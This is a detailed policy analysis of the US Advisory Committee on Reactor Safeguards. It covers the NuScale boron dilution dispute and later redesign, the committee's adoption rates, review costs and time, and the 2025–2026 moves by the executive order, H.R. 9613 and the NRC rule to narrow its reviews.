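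Lu then roughly estimated how often this would damage a core. He estimated that the emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years, that there would be enough boron for dangerous dilution during a third of each fuel cycle, and that operators would make the wrong move between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times. Multiplying these gives between one accident in 300,000 years and one in 3 million years for each reactor. Lu's own range goes up to one in 30,000 years, which would require the valves to open about ten times as often. He based this on preliminary calculations and stressed that the views were his own. He formally declined to support the relevant parts of the staff's safety evaluation and suggested that NuScale add a passive system to supply more boron.

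### Approval with questions left open

On 29 July, eight weeks after saying that it could not reach a conclusion, the committee concluded that companies could build and operate the reactor without undue risk to the public, and it recommended approval. It left the question about operators, still unanswered, to the combined licence stage, when a company would apply to build an actual plant and would have to write detailed operating procedures. The members asked to review the recovery plans, the tests of the emergency valves and an updated risk study.

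The committee's members were also divided. Unstable flow in the steam generators could wear out the tubes, and some members thought NuScale should have settled this before it received any approval. The reactor could also restart slowly, at up to 2 per cent of full power, if its most important control rod stuck, and NuScale wanted an exemption from the rule on this. Most members accepted the exemption because the risk was very low, but all agreed that it should not become a precedent. The letter describes both disagreements without naming the members on each side or saying how many there were.

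The staff answered on 25 August. In November, ACRS (2020) told the staff's executive director that it disagreed with the staff's answers to three of its boron recommendations, would return to the subject if a company applied for a licence, and did not need a response. In a longer public memo, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, ACRS member José March-Leuba (2020) described three ways that diluted water might reach the core and argued that the NRC should not issue a combined licence before reviewing the risk.

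Waiting made sense because the operating procedures did not exist yet and nobody could build the reactor on a design approval alone. But it also let the staff approve the design without changing their position, and the commissioners did not have to choose between the two views as they had in 2011. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC certified the design in 2023.

### The redesign and the report of May 2025

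The committee reviewed the design again when NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460, rather than in response to a licence application. The US460 has up to six modules, each generating about 77 megawatts of electricity from 250 megawatts of heat. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) returns to the main issues from the first review.

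| Issue in July 2020 | What NuScale did | Committee's view in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Boron dilution and restart | Added riser holes at several heights and baskets of boron that dissolve into the recirculating water; no longer asked for the exemption | Resolved |
| Reliability of the emergency valves | Completed tests | Resolved |
| Unstable flow in the steam generators | Set a limit on time spent in unstable conditions, with monitoring and tube inspections | Adequate, with further proof to come from the first module |
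| Gas sampling that might let radioactive material out of the containment | Added a device that keeps oxygen too low for hydrogen to burn | Resolved |
| Gaps in the risk study | Made a new study for the changed design | Adequate |

The boron baskets are close to what Lu had suggested. They supply boron without pumps, electricity or operator action, which fits a design meant to stay safe for 72 hours without intervention.

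NuScale's calculations still showed only a small margin against a restart. The company argued that several of its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, and the staff ran their own simulations of how the water would mix. The committee found this convincing but recommended that NuScale quantify the effect of its pessimistic assumptions, and that operators demonstrate enough margin for each new load of fuel. It did not ask the staff for a formal response to the letter.

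NuScale reduced the steam generator problem but did not eliminate it. The reactor may still enter the unstable conditions while starting up or running at low power, and the tubes will slowly accumulate damage. The committee wrote in 2020 that some uncertainty would remain until somebody built and ran a module, and that was still true in 2025.

### Whether the advice caused the redesign

The committee's 2025 report attributes the new riser holes and the boron baskets to concerns from the first review. The committee is describing its own influence, but two other documents support its claim. The staff's account places NuScale's internal report after the committee's meetings, and Lu, who was arguing with his own colleagues, wrote that the members' questions prompted his work.

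NuScale had other reasons to make changes. It was already redesigning the modules for higher power and pressure, so new parts cost less than they would have in a finished plant. In the first approval, the staff had also refused to treat the steam generators and the gas monitoring as settled, which would have left every future customer with open questions. Resolving those questions made the reactor easier to sell. The committee's advice best explains why NuScale worked on the boron problem, but the company could afford such a thorough solution because of the new application.

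Political pressure is a less likely cause. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, reported that the White House was pressing the NRC to work faster, and the NRC's *NuScale US460* shows that approval came two months early. The committee also held 70 per cent fewer meetings than in the first review and wrote one letter instead of 28. This pressure might explain a shorter review, but it gave NuScale no reason to add equipment.

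The burden of proof also fell on different parties in the two disputes. NuScale still had to persuade the regulator, and it could change its design because the reactor had not been built. In the pressure dispute, 79 operating reactors already departed from the old guidance. To take the credit away from them, the NRC would have had to show that the change brought a substantial increase in safety and was worth its cost. Even a stricter rule for new applications would have raised the question of why those reactors could keep the credit. The committee's argument about pressure may have been as sound as its argument about boron, but its recommendation was much harder for the NRC to adopt.

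### What outsiders could see

In both cases people outside the NRC could follow the disagreement as it happened, which Governor Williams could not do in 1956. The committee publishes its letters, meeting transcripts and slides, as a member reminded the public at the start of the July 2020 session. NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*, an online index, lists the date of the staff's response beside each letter that needed one. The 2011 voting record also shows which commissioners doubted parts of the decision they supported.

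Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* quoted the June 2020 letter and March-Leuba's remark at an April meeting that NuScale's solution had "10 single failure points". But NuScale had begun changing its design before the letter came out, so questions raised in the review seem to have mattered more than press coverage.

Outsiders could not fully check the calculation in Lu's paper. It depends on how thoroughly NuScale assumed the water would mix, and the public version has blanks where the paper describes that assumption. The letters were also hard to understand. In August 2020, Sarah Fields of the campaign group Uranium Watch told the committee that it had not clearly explained its concerns about boron and a possible return to power, according to the committee's meeting summary.

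## How often the advice is followed and what the reviews cost

Open disagreements like those over containment pressure and boron are unusual. Bowen and colleagues quote the committee's own finding for fiscal year 2023 that the NRC had fully implemented about 85 per cent of its recommendations, or was going to, and had partly implemented the rest or soon would.

### What the 85 per cent measures

The committee itself judged whether the staff had fully implemented its recommendations, and it counted promised changes as well as completed ones.

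Bowen and colleagues don't say how many recommendations the percentage is based on, and the number may be small. The committee issued 22 reports that year, and many of its letters requested no action. In the NRC's online index, *ACRS 2023 Letter Reports*, five consecutive letters from June and July have no reply date. Four concern companies' technical reports or fuel tests, and the fifth forwards the record of an international meeting. The staff replied within 15 days to a September letter about guidance on estimating radioactive releases.

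A percentage also counts a request for a clearer paragraph the same as a request for a new safety system, so a committee could raise its score by asking for less. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) contains more than 1,000 reports. David Ward, then the committee's chairman, wrote in the foreword that some had been landmarks, most had been mundane, and a few "may have been unwise, and better forgotten or rescinded". If he was right, the NRC should not have followed all of the committee's advice.

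Some advice is too general to score. In July 1991 the committee told the NRC that it "would have liked to see a deeper and more deliberate integration" of probabilistic risk assessment into the agency's work. According to Nuclear News, the NRC set up two groups to review its practices and later issued a policy statement on the subject. It is hard to say when, if ever, the recommendation became "fully implemented".

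The rate also depends on what the staff do before the committee writes anything. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, NRC staff and commissioners. It was written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors. Some interviewees said that many NRC reviewers had become good at anticipating the committee's questions and often dealt with them in their presentations. When they do, the committee influences the review without making a recommendation that can be counted.

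One interviewee thought that the staff usually defer to the committee instead of defending their own analysis. If so, some of the 85 per cent reflects a wish to finish the review rather than agreement. But this is only one person's impression, and the staff did not defer in the dispute over containment pressure.

### Site permits and combined licences

Individual applications are more informative than the annual percentage. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, and the committee recommended action on only one, Grand Gulf. The staff did what the committee asked, so the adoption rate for site permits is 100 per cent, based on one recommendation.

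The extra analysis of explosions on the Mississippi improved the evidence for the permit, but Bowen and colleagues report no change to the site or the permit's conditions.

The committee asked for nothing on the other five applications. Four of them had a single subcommittee meeting of four or eight hours. The fifth, Clinch River in Tennessee, had five meetings totalling 23 hours. A count of recommendations doesn't show whether a review was careful and found no problems or was quick and missed them.

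The committee commented more on the eight projects that received combined licences, though it made no recommendations on North Anna 3 or William States Lee. It made many specific recommendations on the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The applicant revised its application in response to one about uncertainty in power measurements. The staff explained why they would handle another, about debris inside the containment, differently. On the South Texas project, the staff agreed that a question about fire hazards needed a general answer and that existing guidance did not cover it. Cases like this mainly benefit later applicants, who get better guidance.

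### Changes that are hard to count

Bowen and colleagues list several older cases in which the committee's advice made reactors safer. One is the Piqua reactor in Ohio, a small plant cooled by an organic liquid. In their account, the committee insisted on a more substantial containment in 1959 and the applicant accepted. The committee's letters show that the applicant had begun to change its plans in 1958.

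The committee first heard about the proposed reactor in Piqua, Ohio, from the AEC's staff in August 1958, before anyone had formally submitted it for review. ACRS's *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958) gave a tentative view that the site was unsuitable. A second letter with the same title (November 1958) gave the reasons: the site was in an urban area with no exclusion zone around the reactor, the local air and water conditions were bad for dispersing radioactive material, and the reactor's organic liquid was a fire hazard. But six days before the date of that letter, the city and the reactor's designer, Atomics International, had already proposed better containment and a new location about a quarter of a mile from the nearest populated area.

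In its May 1959 letter, the committee accepted a revised plan on several conditions, including that the applicant build the containment "as now described by the applicant" and reduce the rate at which it could leak. By its July 1959 letter, the committee expected the applicant to meet both of these conditions, and ACRS's *Report on Piqua Nuclear Power Facility, Piqua, Ohio* (1961) describes the containment as adequate.

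Counting recommendations would give the committee credit for the containment condition of May 1959, although the applicant had already offered most of what it required. It might also leave out the reactor's move to a new site, because the committee had not formally recommended another site. But the committee had repeatedly objected to the old one, and those objections almost certainly explain the move.

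At the Connecticut Yankee plant, by contrast, a modest request had large effects. The site was closer to people than the AEC's distance criteria allowed, so the committee wrote in a February 1963 letter that the plant would have to rely on proven safety equipment. A year later the committee issued its report on the plant, one of about 30 items listed in the NRC's *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports*. According to Nuclear News, this was the first report to call for a study of control rod ejection.

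In a pressurised water reactor, the control rods pass through housings attached to the reactor vessel. If a housing breaks, the pressure inside the vessel can shoot the rod out of the core. The chain reaction then speeds up very quickly, by an amount that depends on how much that one rod was holding it back. According to Nuclear News, the committee's request led some designers of large reactors to limit the effect of any single rod, and led the makers of large boiling water reactors to add a mechanical restraint.

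Engineers were soon studying the same accident at another plant. *An Analysis of the Rod Ejection Accident in the Yankee Reactor*, dated August 1964, describes the failure of a housing as "virtually incredible", partly because each housing had passed a test at 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the engineers still calculated the consequences. The timing is consistent with the claim that the committee's request spread beyond Connecticut, but does not prove it. A count of recommendations would include all of this as one request for a study.

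Advice on emergency planning took longer to adopt. In 1966 the committee told the AEC that the agency was paying too little attention to what people near a reactor should do after an accident, a subject that new doubts about the containments of large reactors had made more urgent. The AEC studied the question and eventually added Appendix E, which set minimum requirements for emergency plans, to its main licensing regulations. The advice led to a rule for every plant, but anyone checking after a year or two would have recorded the advice as partly implemented at best.

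These examples come mostly from people close to the committee. Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote the Nuclear News article, worked on its staff. Bowen and colleagues rely on him for the emergency planning example and on Okrent, a former member, for the Piqua example. Insiders know the record well, but they tend to remember the successes. A study that traced what happened after a random sample of old letters would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

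### Bodega Bay

The committee was not always more cautious than the staff. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a 325-megawatt reactor at Bodega Head, about 50 miles north of San Francisco and 1,000 feet from the edge of the San Andreas fault zone. ACRS's *Report on Bodega Bay Atomic Park* (1963) supported the project with conditions. The company had to confirm during excavation that the reactor and turbine buildings would not stand on an active fault. The committee also asked the company to consider whether the emergency shutdown systems would work during violent shocks.

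Committee members visited the excavated site in June 1964 and considered the project again in October. For the October meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff prepared *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant* (1964), a report on the earthquake risk. In its letter of 20 October, the committee found "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could operate there without undue hazard to the public, but the staff concluded that the site was unsuitable "at the present state of our knowledge".

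The staff and the committee disagreed less about the engineering than this suggests. The staff thought the design principles were reasonable but worried that nobody had tested them, by experiment or in a real earthquake. The committee also wanted tests or other experimental verification but did not think construction had to wait for them. In 1956 it had left a similar question about the Fermi reactor to the commissioners.

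The AEC published both reports on 27 October, and the company withdrew its application three days later. Its president, Robert Gerdes, pointed out that the committee's twelve "eminent scientists and engineers" had found the plant safe. He called the staff's doubt "a minority view" but said it was enough to make the company withdraw.

The Commission never had to choose between its two sets of advisers, so it neither adopted nor rejected the committee's advice. Publication probably made it harder for the company to continue, because the application still had to go through a public hearing, where opponents could have quoted the regulator's own engineers.

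The committee also supported a reactor planned for Malibu, on the coast west of Los Angeles. Experts disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach, but in its July 1964 review the committee thought the plant would be adequately protected if the applicant took certain precautions, such as placing the emergency power supply high enough. Opponents successfully contested the plant, largely over its earthquake design, and it was never built. The two cases suggest that a second review can be useful even when the second reviewers are less strict, because outsiders can learn from the disagreement where the evidence is weak.

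### How much time the reviews take

Bowen and colleagues measured the time between the staff's nearly finished safety evaluation and the committee's letter, for licensing decisions since 2000.

| Type of approval | Number | Staff's draft to committee's letter | Whole process | Committee's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits | 6 | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licences | 8 | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
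| Construction permits | 2 | about 2.3 months | about 19 months | 11.3% |

This is the basis for their estimate that the reviews took about 3 to 11 per cent of licensing time. The committee took roughly the same number of months in each group, and the percentages differ because some applications took much longer overall. Some companies caused their own delays, such as Dominion, the utility behind North Anna 3, which changed its choice of reactor in 2010 and changed back in 2013. Both construction permits were for test reactors, which face less stringent standards. If the NRC speeds up the rest of licensing, the committee's share of the total time will rise even if its reviews take no longer.

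Grand Gulf raises the average gap for site permits. The gap for the other five averaged 1.6 months, or about 3.5 per cent of the total time, and the averages imply a gap of more than six months at Grand Gulf. The staff then took another 3.7 months to finish their evaluation. The review took 16 per cent of the time for that permit if those months are excluded, and 24 per cent if they are included. Including all of them is unfair to the committee, because the staff took 5.2 months over the same step at another site where the committee had recommended nothing.

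The same thing is clearer for combined licences. Bowen and colleagues say their percentages include the NRC's responses, but the 2.9 per cent figure leaves out the time the staff took to reply to the committee, which averaged 1.4 months. Adding it gives about 4.6 per cent.

They also give 10.9 months as the average time from the committee's report to the staff's final evaluation, but the eight figures they list average 4.3. Four projects took about two months and the other four six or more, regardless of whether the committee had asked for changes. The William States Lee project took 7.6 months with no recommendations from the committee, while Fermi 3 took 1.9 months although the committee had raised four issues.

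These figures leave out work done before the draft evaluation was finished, including many subcommittee meetings and the interim letters on South Texas and North Anna 3. On the other hand, the committee delays a permit only when everything else is ready. If the environmental review finishes last, a quicker letter from the committee would not make the permit come sooner.

### How much money they cost

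The committee's operating costs are public, but the cost of each review is not. Dividing the annual total by the number of reports gives a rough average.

| Fiscal year | Operating cost | Reports | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $6.0 million | 30 | $200,000 |
| 2017 | $6.3 million | 29 | $217,000 |
| 2020 | $5.5 million | 30 | $183,000 |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | 22 | $245,000 |

The average cost per report was highest in the year the committee spent least, because it also wrote the fewest reports that year. About 73 per cent of the 2023 budget, or just under $4 million, paid for the federal employees who support the committee. The members cost $836,000, about $70,000 each.

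Reviews vary too much in size for the average cost per report to be a good guide to any one of them. A topical report may need one subcommittee meeting and one full committee meeting, while the South Texas review had 22 subcommittee meetings. Dividing the 2023 budget by that year's 57 meetings gives about $95,000 a meeting. At that rate, the 22 South Texas meetings would have cost about $2 million. This estimate is still rough, because one full committee meeting usually covers several subjects.

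The largest omission is the time other people spend on the reviews. NRC staff and the applicant's engineers prepare presentations, attend meetings and answer questions. Bowen and colleagues think this time may cost as much as the committee's whole budget, or more. They asked the NRC how many hours its staff spent dealing with the committee on recent construction permits, and the agency replied in November 2025 that this level of detail was not available.

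This omission matters because the unpublished cost is the one an applicant notices most. The NRC bills an applicant directly for the hours its staff spend preparing for meetings about that application. The committee's own budget, as Emche and colleagues explain, is included in the annual fees that all licensees pay.

### Complaints about duplication

Some companies told Emche and colleagues that they were paying for two reviews of the same material. The duplication is in one sense deliberate, because the committee exists to check the staff's work, and Bowen and colleagues think the check is worth having. But the complaint is harder to answer when the committee reviews a design again or goes over the same material in two meetings.

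Emche and colleagues looked at attendance at seven subcommittee meetings between August and October 2022, when the committee had about ten members. Two of the meetings had nine members present, four had eight and one had seven. Eight members attended the full committee meeting that October. A subcommittee is supposed to have three to six members with relevant expertise, so that a small group can do the detailed work for the rest. If nearly everyone attends both the subcommittee and full committee meetings, the staff and the applicant may have to present the same case twice to the same people. The full committee still has to meet to agree on its letter, but it may not need a second full presentation.

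The evidence on preparation is weaker because it comes from interviews, with no count of hours. Interviewees described staff holding several rehearsals for one meeting, and compared some members' questioning to a doctoral examination. They said some members asked about things that interested them but had little to do with safety, and some had recently read newspapers during meetings. They also said that members' behaviour had improved over the years.

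The staff cause some of the trouble themselves. They are supposed to send documents four weeks before a meeting but often miss the deadline, which leaves committee members little time to read them. The staff also do not need to rehearse a reply to every possible question, because their agreement with the committee allows written answers after a subcommittee meeting.

Preparing for a committee meeting can itself improve the review, because reviewers may find and correct weak points in their evaluation while rehearsing. Nobody has measured this benefit either, so the available figures are not enough to tell whether the reviews are worth their full cost.

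Some interviewees thought the committee had helped to hold back digital control systems in nuclear plants because its members' knowledge of the technology was out of date. Emche and colleagues do not describe any particular system that the committee delayed, but advice that keeps better equipment out of a plant could cost far more than the meetings.

Their further argument that every comparable regulator abroad reviews new designs without an equivalent of the committee is too strong. *International Meeting of Nuclear Regulatory Advisory Committees* (2023) lists advisory bodies to the regulators of Finland, France, Japan and the United Kingdom among its contributors. These bodies may do less than the American committee, and two of the British groups cover only natural hazards and graphite, but regulators in other countries clearly get outside technical advice too.

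The committee has accepted part of the criticism. After reviewing eight applications to renew reactor licences, it dropped the subcommittee meeting for renewals and shortened the full committee's discussion. According to Bowen and colleagues, this cut by two-thirds the time that applicants and staff spent with the committee on a renewal.

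## The narrowing of the committee's work in 2025 and 2026

The committee chose to shorten its renewal reviews. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered much larger cuts, and over the next 18 months the NRC took steps to reduce what the committee reviews. Congress has not repealed the 1957 requirement to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications, but that requirement applies only when the committee writes a report. The public can therefore lose the committee's advice on a subject without any change to the publication law.

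### Executive Order 14300

Trump issued Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. In it, he accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the drawbacks of such caution. He told the agency to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, and he wanted American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

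In Section 4(b) of the order, Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" and to focus the committee's reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order does not define those words or name anyone to apply them.

The first sentence put at risk all the work the committee did under a regulation or by custom, such as reviewing licence renewals. It could not end the committee's review of applications to build or operate commercial power reactors, because Section 182b requires the committee to review each one, however ordinary the design, and an executive order cannot override a statute. The NRC could use the novelty test to shorten those reviews but not to skip them.

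Trump also ordered fixed deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and a year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. These should be extended only for delays the applicant causes. The committee has typically taken about two and a half months to report on the staff's draft, which would be 14 per cent of an 18-month limit. The order also requires fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC recovers for each application. Once an application reaches its cap, the agency would have to pay for any further hours its staff spend preparing for committee meetings, which would give it a financial reason to want fewer of them.

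### The Perry and Clinton exemptions

In the summer of 2025, 10 CFR 54.25 still required the Commission to send the committee every application to renew a reactor's licence. A renewal typically adds 20 years to the initial 40. The NRC had approved 89 renewals by July 2025, and according to Bowen and colleagues the committee had reviewed each one.

The NRC then exempted two plants from the requirement, Perry in Ohio on 7 July and Clinton in Illinois on 29 August. An exemption requires a special circumstance, and in both cases the agency cited the executive order, saying that "following the EO is in the public interest". This reason had nothing to do with the condition of either plant, so it would also have justified skipping the committee's review of any other renewal.

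Bowen and colleagues object less to the committee skipping reviews of renewals than to the NRC repeatedly exempting itself from its own regulation, which they think it should change instead. The NRC has handled renewals since 1998 and has well-established guidance for them, so they doubt that most need the committee's attention. They would make skipping the review the default for existing reactors, even for second renewals that take a plant from 60 to 80 years, although the agency has less experience with those. But they would let the committee insist on a review if it saw a reason for one.

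The committee also began to narrow its own work. The NRC explained in its notice for the December 2025 meeting, *731st Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025), that the committee was implementing Section 4(b). The committee now uses a flowchart to limit its reviews to novel or noteworthy issues.

The notice slightly misstates the test as "truly novel and noteworthy". A reactor of familiar design on a site with a serious hazard may be noteworthy without being novel, so it would pass Trump's test but fail the one in the notice.

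A review can concentrate on what is new and still be thorough. When Westinghouse applied in 2002 for approval of its AP1000 reactor, the committee had already reviewed a smaller version, the AP600. The members decided for themselves which of their earlier findings still held, and concentrated on the changes that allowed the new reactor to produce more power. They discussed the AP1000 at 19 meetings and found several areas that needed more analysis. They also considered concerns from an academic at Duke University, and concluded that Westinghouse's figures on one of them were cautious enough.

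### H.R. 9613

On 9 July 2026, Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill that would give that kind of decision to the Commission. A House subcommittee forwarded it on 14 July. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

H.R. 9613, the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the ACRS review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". This limit covers new reactors as well as amendments, so it would end the referral duty that Congress created in 1957. The ACRS could propose a review but could not begin one until the Commission asked for it. The bill does not require the Commission to publish such a proposal or explain a refusal.

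In its remaining reviews, the committee would have to concentrate, as far as practicable, on issues that were novel, important to safety, directly related to reactor design and absent from its earlier work. The danger to Grand Gulf from explosions on the Mississippi would have fit this description poorly, because it came from the site, not the reactor.

The Commission would also gain more control over the members. It would choose their chairman, whom the members now elect, and it could normally appoint a person for at most two four-year terms. A limit on terms would bring in people with more recent expertise, which might address the complaint that members' knowledge of digital control systems was out of date. But the Commission could make an exception for a "compelling need", so a member who hoped for a third term would have a reason not to annoy it.

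The bill keeps the clause that puts each report on an application in the public record, with the same exception for security classification. The Commission still could not withhold an unwelcome report on a power reactor, but it could avoid one by not asking for a review, as the AEC could before 1957. The present law on temporary operating licences assumes that a committee report will exist. Harshbarger's bill adds the words "if applicable", which allows for cases without one.

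### The rule of November 2026

The NRC was meanwhile writing a rule of its own. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's (2025) schedule of the agency's planned rules gave 21 April 2026 as the publication date. The NRC announced the rule on 12 November and published it on 17 November, six days before the executive order's deadline for final rules. It is a direct final rule, so the public had no earlier proposal to comment on, but the NRC is accepting comments until 17 December.

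According to Gayed, the rule deletes 10 CFR 54.25 and removes similar requirements for renewing approvals of sites and standard designs. The Commission may still ask for advice on an unusual renewal. The committee will need the Commission's approval before it studies a hazard common to many reactors. Its reports must cover only the structures, systems and components that matter to safety, which excludes emergency planning outside the plant, security and routine radiation protection.

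The NRC also planned for reactors built in factories and delivered to many sites. The committee would review such a design when the manufacturer applied for its licence, and later applications for individual sites could not reopen the design questions the NRC had settled. This avoids repeated reviews of the same design but makes the first review more important, because a mistake in it would affect every site. The agency had not yet received any applications under Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors.

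Gayed, writing as an investor, thinks the change to licence renewals is the most valuable. He expects it to affect 85 renewals and reports a saving of 87.5 review hours on each, or about 7,400 hours in total. He also reports a saving of $23,000 in travel per renewal, which is surprising because the committee had already let an applicant attend by video. For the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research, he gives a saving of 73,100 hours, almost ten times the total for renewals. If these numbers are right, most of the time saved comes from work that no applicant was waiting for.

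That work is also harder to replace. Under the new rule, the committee would have needed the Commission's approval for the pressure vessel study behind its 1965 letter, and its 1966 advice on emergency planning would have been outside its scope. The commissioners might have approved that study, but judging by their response to the draft on core melting, they are unlikely to have welcomed every such request.

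It is debatable whether the committee's studies of common hazards go beyond the statutory minimum. Section 29, which the NRC quotes on its page about the committee, requires it to advise the Commission on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities". That phrase does not make the advice depend on a request. Harshbarger's bill would add the words "as specifically requested by the Commission", which suggests that the present law has no such limit. A member could therefore argue that the NRC has cut back work that Congress required. The NRC could answer that the section does not expressly let the committee choose its own subjects.

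The chairmen of the NRC and the advisory committee both supported the rule. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reprints the agency's press release, in which the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most" and helps the agency decide on time. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, called the change "reflective of our mission". Halnon's support carries weight because he knows the work well, but he gave it in a press release from the agency that appoints him, not in a committee letter, so it does not show what the other members think.

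### Who should choose

Many people who valued the committee have wanted it to review less, but for more than 60 years they have disagreed about who should decide what it can leave out.

The AEC read the 1957 law as requiring the committee to review amendments to permits and licences as well as new applications. A reactor under construction needed many small amendments, and companies had to present the same material to the staff and then to the committee. In a November 1960 study, the AEC's staff proposed that the committee should not have to review a case if the staff found no substantial new safety issue. Congressional staff agreed that the committee should see only significant, novel or difficult problems, but noted that no technically qualified body existed to select them.

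The committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, told Congress in April 1962 that the members did not want to consider every change "down to the thread of every nut and bolt". But he thought nobody could yet judge the safety consequences of even fairly small changes, so the committee should have a chance to review all the substantial ones. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, wanted to go further than the bill before Congress and let the committee decline to review some applications at all. He thought that decision should "repose in the ACRS and not in the Commission". He argued that the committee existed to check the staff's reviews, and that people would doubt it could do so if the staff chose which ones it saw.

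Congress let the Commission choose whether to send a case to the committee, but only for amendments. Loren Olson, an AEC commissioner, had assured Congress that in practice the agency would keep sending all the changes and let the committee sort through them. The law that passed in August 1962 did not include that assurance.

In 1974, when applications were arriving much faster, the AEC asked Congress to let the commissioners also choose which new applications the committee would review. The NRC, which replaced the AEC the next year, proposed instead that the committee choose, except when the Commission specifically asked for a review. The committee's chairman, William Kerr, wrote that the members supported this unanimously. Congress adopted neither proposal.

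The recent proposals mostly follow the one from 1974. Emche and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), wanted the Commission to direct the committee to novel and safety-significant issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, is the most critical of the reviews' value, calling them "lengthy" and "often redundant" to the staff's work.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who would choose |
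|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2023 | End compulsory review of all reactor applications | The Commission |
| ACRS Reform Act, 2024 | Limit reviews to novel issues or significant safety concerns | The NRC |
| Idaho National Laboratory, April 2025 | Delete Section 182b | Probably the Commission |
| Nuclear Energy Institute, July 2025 | End reviews of combined licences for approved designs | Congress, by a fixed exclusion |
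| Energy Innovation Reform Project and Center for the National Interest, August 2025 | Limit reviews to "new and novel applications" | Not specified |
| Bowen and colleagues, April 2026 | Let the committee decline reviews | The committee |
| H.R. 9613, July 2026 | End compulsory review of all reactor applications | The Commission |

Of the outside proposals, Bowen and colleagues describe only Idaho National Laboratory's as ending the requirement to publish reports on applications. The laboratory would delete all of Section 182b, including the publication clause. Removing the clause may be unintentional, and it would be easy to avoid. H.R. 9613 rewrites the same section and keeps the clause.

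The Nuclear Energy Institute's proposal is narrower, because the committee would still review each new design once. But when several combined licence applications share a design, the NRC's regulations already limit the committee's review to what is specific to each application, such as the site. If "eliminate" means "prohibit", the committee could not review a site even if the Commission wanted it to.

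There is a reasonable case for letting the Commission choose the committee's work. The commissioners answer to Congress for the agency's schedule and budget. The committee does not pay for the hours its questions take up, so it may take on too much if it chooses its own work.

Bowen and colleagues give two reasons for trusting the committee with the choice instead. The first is close to Kennedy's. The commissioners know less about reactors than the committee does, so they would rely on advice from staff, who might prefer that nobody examined their analysis.

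The second reason is political pressure on the commissioners. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and others have told Congress they worry about further dismissals. An administration official reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark but said he had pushed back.

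This choice matters more than it did in 1974 because the executive order limits the committee to the minimum that the statute requires. If Congress removed the compulsory reviews, that minimum would fall to zero for new applications, and the commissioners would need to justify each review they requested, despite an order to keep the committee's work as small as possible.

Letting the committee choose which reviews to do would not make it fully independent, because the Commission would still appoint its members. The committee has shown with renewals that it will cut reviews it considers unnecessary, and the compulsory reviews take up only a small part of licensing time. A few wasted reviews seem a smaller risk than commissioners under pressure not asking for an opinion they expect to dislike.

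The committee could also save time without a new law. Bowen and colleagues suggest that, in a routine case, it write to the Commission early to say that it has looked at the application and sees no need for a more detailed review. Their example is another AP1000 reactor at the Vogtle site in Georgia, since the committee has already reviewed both the design and the location. The public would still get a letter, and the committee itself would decide whether a detailed review was needed.

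### Palisades, the licensing overhaul and Long Mott

The committee has continued to publish letters since the order, including on subjects the statute did not require it to review. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner then became the first in the country to try to restart a closed nuclear plant. The case was not routine, but it did not need a new construction permit or operating licence, so Section 182b did not require a review.

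In its letter of 22 September 2025, the committee found the restart plan sound. It noted that conditions particular to Palisades might have caused more stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment, and it advised the staff on how to resolve the problem. The members also promised to follow the restart and first period of operation to check that their findings still held. Under the November 2026 rule, they may need the Commission's approval for such follow-up work.

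The committee's July 2026 letter concerns an extensive set of proposed safety standards, on which Section 29 requires its advice. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal, and NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would affect eight parts of the agency's regulations. The committee published its letter but prepared it partly in closed subcommittee sessions.

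Bowen and colleagues had warned of this difficulty in April. Under another executive order, from February 2025, the White House reviews whether the NRC's actions fit the president's priorities, and new limits restrict what can be shared publicly about rules in preparation. The committee normally has to meet in public, so it cannot easily discuss a text that the public may not see, which probably explains the closed sessions. Outsiders could read the committee's conclusions but could not follow the whole discussion between members and staff, whereas they largely could with NuScale.

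The October 2026 letter on Long Mott is part of the work that the statute still requires the committee to do. X-energy and the chemicals company Dow need a construction permit for the plant, which they plan to build in Texas, so the committee had to review their application and the NRC had to make the committee's report public. The reactors also pass the novelty test easily, because they use helium as a coolant and every commercial power reactor now running in the United States uses water.

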